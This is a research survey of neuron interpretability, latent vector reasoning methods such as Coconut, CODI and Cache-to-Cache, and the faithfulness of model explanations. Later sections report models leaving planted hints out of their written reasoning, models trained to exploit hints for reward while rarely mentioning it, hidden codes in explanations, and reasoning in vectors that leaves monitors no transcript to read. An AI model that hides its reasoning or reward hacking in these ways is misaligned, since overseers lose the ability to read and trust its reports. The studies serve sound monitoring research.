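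The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responded only to tennis, the description "sport" would pass nearly every time. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what matters about a neuron's strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

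In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. They interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens, which links a vector to the words it makes more likely. It does this by averaging, over many positions in text, how a small change at one layer would affect the model's output (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

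One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it made "John" more likely. The neuron would seem to combine unrelated concepts if judged by its inputs alone, and the automatic description of those inputs had not mentioned the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers.

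The two studies count different things, so the 1% does not confirm Cammarata's 90%. Judged by its output, a neuron that adds "John" has one function, but a person who sees it active still doesn't know which John the model is representing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that noise from some positions corrupts the J-lens's average, so they built an improved version.

Readable neurons have the same practical weakness as autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did, and using them requires neither a second network nor labels.

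### Where compression may remain

The first detailed reply to Goodfire came in late November from a pseudonymous group. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. They tested 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
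|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, smallest (270 million weights) | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| Gemma 3, largest (27 billion weights) | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description, nobody could read them all to understand one word of output. Arora and colleagues' circuits suggest that a much smaller set of neurons can explain a narrow behaviour, but someone has to choose that set and could choose the wrong one.

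The group also questioned whether the neurons in a mixture of experts are as selective as they look. If the router sends only certain kinds of tokens to a group of neurons, those neurons will appear specialised whatever they compute. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends less on the token, and hasn't yet delivered its promised test of the 90% estimate.

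It is also unclear how well the results hold up on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying nonsense, newly invented patterns, and prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Descriptions that agents wrote from ordinary text could fail on unfamiliar input, which is where people most need an explanation.

Even if each MLP neuron had one clear meaning, other parts of the model could still use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream has to carry everything that later layers might need, so it is under more pressure to compress, while overlap everywhere would create too much noise. In the original transformer design, each MLP layer also has four times as many neurons as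 the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles. Even neurons with one clear meaning each therefore have meanings that overlap in the residual stream.

The claim that networks store concepts in an unreadable compressed form is therefore too broad. Much of the apparent disorder in neurons seems to have come from older architectures and from tools that examined only what activates a neuron. The residual stream probably still compresses concepts, so its numbers are hard to interpret until the right directions are found. Some researchers avoid relying on either conclusion by training networks whose weights are mostly zero, which leaves fewer connections to untangle.

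## Models that reason or exchange information in vectors instead of words

Language models usually solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. People can read these steps, though the steps don't always accurately describe what the model computed. In latent reasoning, a model keeps its intermediate steps as vectors instead of writing them out. Two models can also pass vectors to each other directly.

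Models save time when they reason or exchange information in vectors instead of words. In small models that solve school arithmetic, researchers can often find the intermediate results in the vectors. But those models learned from written solutions, and the vectors of a model trained without them might be much harder to interpret.

### What a model discards when it picks a word

To choose its next token, a language model multiplies the last layer's activation by a vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, which the model turns into a probability. It then picks one token and feeds only that token back into the first layer.

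Suppose a model gives "30" a probability of 0.5 and "40" a probability of 0.4, and picks "30". The next input is the same as if the model had given "30" a probability of 0.99. Some of this detail is still available in the activations from earlier tokens, which attention layers can use. But each layer can use only what the layers below it produced, so information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the chosen token.

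One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

An activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, occupies

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

The second figure is nearly 4,000 times the first, but it measures storage rather than information used. An uncompressed photograph of a blank wall takes up as much memory as one of a crowded street. Similarly, an activation's numbers may partly repeat one another, and later layers may respond identically to many slightly different activations. Tokens also carry less information than their maximum, with about 3.7 bits per token in the stories that Zhong and colleagues measured.

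*Reflections on Neuralese* argues that picking a token loses almost all the information in the last layer, but also warns that the ratio between the two ceilings is unlikely to hold in practice. (Neuralese, the name Andreas and colleagues gave to agents' vector messages, is now also a common name for latent reasoning.)

### Coconut: feeding the activation back

The best-known method of latent reasoning is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. It works as follows:

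1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens latent reasoning.
2. It takes the last layer's activation and uses it as the next input, where the vector for a chosen token would normally go.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times, six for arithmetic problems.
4. A second marker closes latent reasoning, and the model writes its answer in words.

Nobody knows what the right vectors would be, so Hao and colleagues start from written solutions and gradually take them away. One problem in their data concerns a man who cuts his grass to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. It grows half an inch a month, each cut costs $100, and the question is how much he pays per year. The written solution has four steps:

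4 − 2 = 2
2 ÷ 0.5 = 4
12 ÷ 4 = 3
3 × 100 = 300

The model first learns to write all four steps. In the next stage, two vectors replace the first step and the model writes the other three. Then four vectors replace the first two steps, and six replace the first three. The final stage drops the fourth step, so the model writes the answer directly after the six vectors.

The loss counts errors only in the text that follows the vectors, so training favours vectors that help the model predict the rest of the solution. Hao and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the vectors to encode the steps they replaced.

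The gradual stages were essential. When Hao and colleagues trained a model on the final stage alone, it got 14.4% of the problems right, no better than a model that answered immediately. As in Chauhan and Bera's robot tasks, a channel with plenty of capacity was not enough for training to find a good code.

### CODI: matching a written solution

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a single round of training in which one model plays two parts. As the teacher, it learns to write out the solution and the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer, passing each vector through a small extra network before feeding it back. The loss has three terms:

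loss = α × (teacher's errors) + β × (student's errors) + γ × (distance between their activations)

Shen and colleagues measure the distance between the teacher's and student's activations at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", across all layers. The teacher's activation there reflects the written steps before it, so the student has to reach a similar state using its vectors. They leave out the last written step because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. Without the distance term, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 24.5%.

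Both teams tested their methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table gives accuracy and the average time per problem.

| Model and method | Immediate answer | Vectors | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 16.5%, 0.03 s | 34.1%, 0.09 s | 42.9%, 0.26 s |
| GPT-2, CODI | 19.1%, 0.04 s | 43.7%, 0.06 s | 44.1%, 0.17 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 30.9%, 0.16 s | 55.6%, 0.27 s | 61.6%, 0.73 s |

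Shen and colleagues found that reasoning in vectors was nearly three times as fast as writing out the steps as bare equations, and about six times as fast as writing them in full sentences.

Coconut's six vectors replaced about 23 tokens. That is fewer than four tokens per vector, far below the ratio of 4,000, and the model still made more mistakes.

### Cache-to-Cache: one model reading another's internal state

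Language models that work together normally send each other text. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) lets one model use another's internal state directly. As a transformer processes text, each attention layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the key to find the earlier token and the value to retrieve information from it. These vectors make up the key-value cache.

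Both models read the same question. A third network, the fuser, combines the first model's cache with the second's and adds the result to the second's cache. The second model then writes the answer. Fu and colleagues leave both language models unchanged and train only the fuser, to reduce the second model's errors in predicting good responses.

In the main tests, Qwen3-0.6B wrote the answers and was paired with three partner models. Exchanging caches beat exchanging text by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points on average, depending on the partner. It was also about 2.5 times faster, mainly because the partner no longer had to write an explanation one token at a time.

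Further tests help to show where the improvement came from. These are averages over four multiple-choice tests, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the partner:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Second model alone | 37.0% |
| Second model alone, after extra training | 41.5% |
| Text from the partner | 42.6% |
| Cache from a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Cache from the partner | 48.0% |

The partner's cache raised accuracy by 11 points, but the cache from a copy of the second model raised it by 9.4. Only about 1.5 points can therefore be attributed to information the partner had and the second model lacked. The fuser also had 478 million trained weights, almost as many as the second model, while the text exchange involved no training. A fairer test would also train the models to use each other's text.

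Fu and colleagues suggest that sharing a cache could help privacy because the models don't produce explicit text. This also leaves an auditor with no transcript to read. Fu and colleagues also found cases in which the first model misunderstood the question and misled the second. If the models had used text, a person could at least have looked for the mistake in the message.

### How much the models need their vectors

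Deciphering a vector is useful only if the model uses it. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, Coconut, which reasons in vectors, scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its steps. Hao and colleagues proposed that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, letting the model search many paths in parallel. In one puzzle, the most probable option after the first vector had a probability of only 0.33. After the second vector, the model assigned a probability of 0.87 to a category that followed from a different option.

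In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether the models needed this search. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, then ended latent reasoning early to force an answer. On ProsQA and another set of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer even without any reasoning vectors. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it to reach the same answer.

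Next, they trained models that could answer immediately, in written steps or with vectors, so that all three modes had learned from the same solutions. On the logic puzzles, Coconut's vectors gave no advantage over an immediate answer, and CODI's results differed by at most 0.4 points. The high scores therefore seem to come from training on the solutions. This is consistent with Hao and colleagues' own results, in which a version that went through the same stages without any vectors scored 95.5% on ProsQA.

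On arithmetic, all the models needed some of their vectors, but the vectors may have helped less than the first comparisons suggested. Another team trained a single CODI model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, to answer in all three ways. On GSM8K it scored 36.7% when it answered immediately, 41.6% with vectors and 42.1% with written steps. Vectors added about 5 points over answering immediately, whereas the difference was about 25 points in Shen and colleagues' comparison with a separately trained model.

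### Reading the steps of an arithmetic problem

Because the vectors come from the last layer, researchers can put them through the step that normally picks a word and see which tokens score highest. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this for a problem about someone who solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 scored highest at successive points in the sequence, with 3 and 10 among the high-scoring tokens before 30, and 5 and 8 among those before 40.

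To check this at scale, they looked for complete correct solutions among the ten highest-scoring tokens for each vector. A solution counted only if the numbers going into each calculation appeared before its result. In one version of the test, those numbers could also come from the question.

| Model | Solution found, vectors only | Solution found, question's numbers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 65% | 93% |
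| The other three models | 8–17% | 65–71% |

These are shares of the problems that the models answered correctly. The headline range of 65% to 93% depends on taking numbers from the question. That is reasonable because the model can also look back at the question, but it means that the vectors of three of the four models mostly reveal intermediate results. The symbols for adding or multiplying rarely appeared in any model's vectors, so the researchers had to fill in the operations from the known solution.

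Solutions to other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists of tokens were not so long that any solution could be found in them. But most of those solutions started with the wrong numbers, so incorrect calculations with the right numbers would be a tougher comparison.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also built a method that does not require the solution. It picks a calculation that may have produced the number in a vector, changes one of the numbers in the question, and checks whether the vector changes to the new result. For example, if a vector seems to hold 10 × 3 = 30, changing 3 crosswords to 4 in the question should change the 30 to 40.

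For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step needed only one successful change out of three, and for 67% when each step needed all three. It found full solutions far less often for wrong answers. This is better evidence that a vector tracks a particular calculation, but it does not show that the final answer depends on the vector.

### Changing the vectors to see what happens

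The researchers who worked with the three-mode CODI model tested that dependence with problems such as this one: a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each member recruits 2 people. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24.

They began with the logit lens, which applies a model's word-picking step to activations from any layer to see which words score highest. It showed the first intermediate result in the third vector and the second in the fifth. They also used linear probes, the small classifiers described earlier. The most convincing evidence came from patching, which replaces an activation with one from another prompt to see how the output changes.

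Accuracy stayed the same when the replacement came from problems with the same intermediate result, and fell when the result was different. Replacing the fifth vector also changed some answers to the number that the new value implied, and this happened much more often than with a random vector. Most answers did not change, probably because the model could still work from the original question.

To rule out that alternative, the team blurred the numbers in the question by averaging activations over many versions of it. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well, so the model seems to use its vectors mainly for those results.

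In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried similar changes on Coconut and CODI models with up to 8 billion weights. They found that a linear map could turn the vectors into close matches for the activations behind written steps. They call the early vectors "causal hubs" with disproportionate control over the answer.

| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
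| Remove all vectors | 10.7% |
| Remove all but the first | 8.7% |
| Push an early vector towards the answer | 21.5–24.1% |
| Swap in another problem's vectors | 2.5% |
| Swap in another problem's written steps | 95.0% |

These figures only weakly support the idea of causal hubs. Nearly nine in ten answers stayed the same without any vectors. Pushing a vector had more effect, but the researchers used the correct answer to work out the direction of the stronger of the two pushes. This shows that the model can respond to an early vector, but not that the vector normally controls the answer. Swapping in another problem's written steps changed almost every answer, while swapping in its vectors changed very few. The swapped vectors moved the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written steps, but the shift from the vectors was rarely large enough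 to change the answer.

Chang and colleagues also used their findings to adjust the vectors while the models worked. Accuracy rose in every test, but by no more than 1.8 points.

### Whether larger models would be as readable

Arithmetic reasoning is unusually easy to interpret because each intermediate result is a number with its own token. An intermediate step in planning a software project or judging someone's motives may have no single word that a logit lens could find.

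Training also matters. Coconut starts from written steps and CODI learns to write them alongside its vectors, which encourages both to reuse the structure of human solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may be an artefact of this training. Learning latent reasoning from reward alone would not push a model towards that structure. Coconut's failure without its training stages suggests that this kind of learning is hard, but a much larger training run might succeed.

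Some evidence suggests that the readable part is incomplete. Shen and colleagues took the intermediate results they could decode from CODI's vectors and trained GPT-2 to write them out as its reasoning. GPT-2 scored 34.0%, or 35.7% with the operations included, compared with CODI's 43.7%. Information that the decoding missed may explain the difference, although CODI also benefited from learning from full solutions.

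*Reflections on Neuralese* gives a more general reason for doubt. A vector improves on a token only by carrying information that would be lost by picking a token, so translating the vector back into tokens loses that information. This argument holds when vectors make a model more capable. But a vector can also save time while carrying only information that a few words could express, as may happen in the small arithmetic models.

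Model size has had mixed effects. The method of changing numbers in the question worked about equally well on CODI's two models, but the share of Coconut's solutions it verified was up to 49 percentage points lower on Llama 3.2 1B than on GPT-2. Larger models have also gained less accuracy from Coconut. Hao and colleagues report that, compared with answering immediately, Coconut raised accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% for a model with 3 billion weights and from 42.2% to 43.6% for one with 8 billion. They suggest that long training on text makes it harder for a model to switch to vectors. If so, we can learn little from the small models about one that learned to use vectors from the beginning.

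### What the laboratories have disclosed

In early September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model made less of the model's thinking visible. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source, who described the technique as recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer.

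A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once before it picks a token. If a model has 40 layers and runs the middle 20 twice, it performs 60 layers of computation per token. Unlike Coconut in its final stage, it still writes out a chain of thought, but it needs to write less because it can do more computation between tokens.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that, if the report was accurate, this could be the biggest setback for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, the company's 2023 model. According to Hashim, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Pachocki also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which urged developers to consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor written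 reasoning.

Pachocki's figure limits how many steps the model can take in sequence before it has to write something down, but it does not measure how much the model achieves in those steps. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

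Latent reasoning is therefore a matter of degree, and even an ordinary transformer may do more of it as it improves. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence linking latent reasoning to text prediction and called on all leading laboratories to publish figures for their own models. According to the post, OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring chains of thought. One possible replacement is to read the activations themselves. The tests on Coconut and CODI examined only a few vectors at known positions, but in a large model's ordinary computation, the intermediate steps could be in any layer and at any token.

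## What makes an explanation faithful and what makes it only plausible

An explanation based on a model's activations or its written reasoning can be convincing but wrong. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people whether an explanation convinces them. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has the correct explanation to compare against. Researchers instead test it by changing something, such as the input or an activation, and checking whether the model responds as the explanation implies.

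Language models' explanations of their own answers often fail tests of faithfulness. In experiments published in 2026, across twelve models, the models acknowledged a planted hint in about 70% of the cases where they had followed it. For some models, this figure changed by 20 to 30 percentage points depending on how the researcher judged the reasoning.

### Why people's approval does not show faithfulness

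Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Asking people to judge an explanation therefore measures its plausibility. Comparing it with the reasons people give for the same answer also measures plausibility, because the model may have reached that answer in a different way.

An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. But they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the program reached its answers.

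Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it will fail to match that computation on some inputs, and a critic can refute almost any method by finding one. They call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. A method might be dependable for film reviews but not for answering questions. They leave the design of such a measure as a challenge for the field.

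### Accurate explanations that still mislead

Some systems split a decision between two modules. A selector highlights part of a text, and a predictor answers using only the highlighted words. Many researchers therefore considered these highlights faithful by construction.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show why this isn't enough. Training rewards the two modules for getting the answer right, so the selector can work out the answer itself and pass it on in code. For example, it might highlight commas in negative reviews and full stops in positive ones. The highlights would accurately show what the predictor used, but a reader would learn nothing about why a review was classified as negative. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, and it works the same way as the private codes described earlier.

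To test whether real highlights could contain such a code, they trained another classifier to guess a model's answers from the positions of the highlights, without the words. For one model, the classifier guessed right 69% of the time on film reviews, where chance was 50%, and 41% on news articles, where chance was 25%. The positions therefore held information about the answer, although this does not prove that the predictor used it.

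The selector can also highlight a more acceptable reason than the one that determined its choice. Suppose a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews and to imitate highlights made by people, who would not mark a country as a reason. It highlights "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". If the film had been about Hawaii, the predictor would have output "positive".

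Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to the way people read purposes into explanations. A reader may take highlighted words for a summary the model made before deciding, or for evidence it found afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation aligned if it is causally accurate and the model also behaves as people will infer from the explanation.

Their remedy is to have the predictor answer first, using the full text. The selector then looks for words that lead the predictor to the same answer, and a final step checks that they do. Hidden codes no longer help, because the selector doesn't influence the answer. The method guarantees only that the selected words support the answer; other words may have mattered just as much.

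### Removing the evidence or keeping only the evidence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for explanations that cite part of a text. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its answer after reading text x, and let r be the words that the explanation cites:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the real evidence should make the model less confident. Its sufficiency should be close to zero or negative, because the real evidence should be enough by itself.

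Suppose a review says that the plot is dull and the jokes are stale, and a model gives it a 0.90 probability of being negative. The explanation cites only "dull". The probability is still 0.85 without that word, because "stale" remains, so comprehensiveness is 0.05. If the explanation had cited both words, removing them might have lowered the probability to 0.30, for a score of 0.60. A low score can therefore mean that the model had other evidence, even if it used the cited word.

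Sufficiency has the opposite weakness. If "dull" alone gives a probability of 0.88, the score is an excellent 0.02, even though the explanation leaves out "stale". If the model tends to answer "negative" whatever the input, almost any word will appear sufficient. Neither score shows how the model used the words.

DeYoung and colleagues applied the scores to several ways of ranking words by importance, including attention weights and LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. The table compares these with random rankings. Agreement with people measures how highly each method ranked the words that people had marked as evidence. Comprehensiveness is averaged over removals of between 1% and 50% of the words.

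| Task | Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |
| Commonsense questions | Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| Commonsense questions | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 |
| Commonsense questions | Random | 0.594 | 0.072 |
| Checking claims | Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 |
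| Checking claims | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 |
| Checking claims | Random | 0.244 | 0.034 |

On film reviews, attention agreed better with people, but removing the words LIME chose changed the model's answer more. Anyone choosing a method by its agreement with people would have picked the less faithful one. On commonsense questions, attention agreed with people barely better than a random ranking did. LIME scored highest on both measures on two of the seven tasks, including checking claims. The comparison somewhat favours LIME, since both LIME and the comprehensiveness score work by removing words.

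### Why deleting words distorts the scores

Deleting words leaves a text unlike anything in the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To score a word's importance, a researcher replaces the word with a blank symbol and measures the change in the output. But the blank symbol never appeared in training, so the model's response to it depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights.

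Suppose a model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it happens to give the blank symbol 0.90, the word's importance is the difference, 0.05. If another training run gives the blank 0.10, the importance is 0.85, even though both models learned the same thing about "superb".

Some researchers had objected that a drop in confidence could come from either the missing information or the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. The problem is that people assume the score measures what the model learned from its data, when much of it may reflect something else.

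One experiment measured how much the method of deletion matters by removing the same random words in five ways. On film reviews, replacing the words with vectors of zeros made a model up to 10 points less accurate than replacing them with the blank symbol. The other methods included cutting the words out of the text and blocking the model's attention to them.

Their remedy is to include texts with most of the words missing in the training data. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points on complete texts and rose by up to 22.9 points on incomplete ones. For yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best comprehensiveness score that a random search could find also fell, from 56 to 32 points. Some of this fall may have happened because the retrained models relied on different words. The remedy doesn't help someone who has to explain a model they can't retrain.

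The random search tried many random sets of words, kept whichever scored best, and beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that simple methods can reach near-optimal scores without producing explanations that anyone would reasonably call more faithful, and concludes that the scores are unsuitable as benchmarks. Hase and colleagues, however, think it is safe to search for high scores once a model has trained on incomplete texts. Even then, redundant evidence such as "dull" and "stale" would make the scores unreliable, so they are more useful for identifying bad explanations than for confirming good ones.

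### Predicting behaviour and changing internal states

An explanation should help people predict what the model will do. In a test called forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation, and guess the model's answer without access to the model. Researchers can also change the input and ask whether the answer will change. A simple measure of the explanation's value is

gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

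This test catches explanations that cite the wrong cause. If an explanation attributes a loan rejection to the applicant's income, but a higher income never changes the outcome, people who believe the explanation will predict the model's decisions badly.

A wrong explanation can still help people predict a model's answers. Claude says it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but Anthropic found that it uses two parallel paths. Claude's explanation would still let anyone predict its answer, 95, and its answers to other sums that it gets right. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests based on prediction assume that two systems reason in the same way if they make the same predictions. To tell the two methods apart, a tester would need sums on which they give different answers, perhaps because they produce different mistakes.

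Changing an internal state tests the computation more directly. For an explanation that says a certain activation led to the answer,

effect = p(answer) − p(answer after replacing the activation)

Evidence for an explanation is most convincing when the explanation predicts the specific new answer a model will give after its features are changed. For example, swapping in features for California changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

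If replacing an activation doesn't change the answer, the model may have had another route to it. The models that solved arithmetic problems in vectors, for example, could often work from the numbers in the question instead. A replaced activation can also be as unnatural as a text with missing words. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

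### When models explain themselves

Most people who want an explanation from a chatbot ask it for one or read its written reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that training favours plausibility in these self-explanations. Language models learn from human writing and from human ratings of their responses, so they become good at producing reasons a person might give. Neither kind of training checks those reasons against the model's computation.

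In 2023, Turpin and colleagues changed questions in ways that should not have affected the answers, such as reordering the options. In one example, a model was asked whether it was plausible that the footballer David Silva took a throw-in. It chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the researchers swapped the options, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Neither explanation mentioned the position of the option.

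In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the text. This suggests that the reasoning may be unfaithful but doesn't prove it, because reasoning the model did not need could still describe its computation correctly.

Anthropic tested reasoning models in 2025, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. The procedure has three steps:

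1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the question again with a hint. If it switches to the hinted answer, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it.
3. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length was not a sign of openness. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

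Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young then judged their reasoning in two ways. One was to ask Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other was to search for telltale phrases and send only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table shows half of the models:

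| Model | Acknowledged the hint, judged by phrases and panel | Acknowledged the hint, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other. The methods probably differ because a model's output can mention a hint without stating that the hint affected its answer. For instance, it could note that a professor favours B, then appear to work through the question independently and arrive at B. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge might not.

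DeepSeek-R1's rate is also far above the 39% that Anthropic found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judges used different criteria. The two figures therefore can't show whether models are becoming more faithful. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may have happened by chance. In those cases, the model would have had no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

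The differences between kinds of hint are more informative, because the same models answered the same questions with each kind. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, models acknowledged a hint 35.5% of the time when it was presented as their own earlier answer, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 79.4% when it was an answer obtained through unauthorized access. Someone who monitors written reasoning may therefore catch rule-breaking more easily than the social pressures that lead a model to agree with its user.

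A monitor's success also depends on which text it reads. Reasoning models write a long working text before a shorter final answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in the working text in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither text in another 11.8%. A person who read only the final answers would therefore have seen no acknowledgment of the hint in about two thirds of cases. Many companies now show users only a summary of the working text.

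Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents models that contradict themselves, for example by answering yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" It also tests whether models notice illogical steps in their own reasoning when asked to check for them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 questions in which people had confirmed such a step, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of their errors, but these results are weak evidence that Claude could tell which steps were wrong.

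Hint tests look for one known omission and can miss others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changes ordinary prompts and checks how the model's behaviour responds. It found cases in which the written reasoning left out important parts of the decision, and others in which the reasoning stated no false cause but nobody could have predicted the model's action from it.

### Reasoning that the model needs to write down

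A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything about the hint. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that hint tests therefore underestimate how much a monitor could learn from a model's written reasoning on harder tasks. If a task takes more computation than the model can do without written steps, the model has to write the steps out, and a monitor may be able to read them.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this by giving eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, hints that pointed to wrong answers. Some hints stated the answer directly, while others required a calculation to find it. All the models followed the direct hints more often than chance would explain, often without acknowledging them. When the hint required a calculation, most models' unacknowledged use of it fell to about the level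 of chance.

This supports the argument but does not show why the models behaved as they did. They may have been unable to work out the harder hints silently, or they may have been less inclined to follow a hint once they had to reason about it openly, and the researchers could not separate these explanations. They also measured only whether the calculation appeared in the text, and did not test whether a monitor could have understood it if the model had disguised it.

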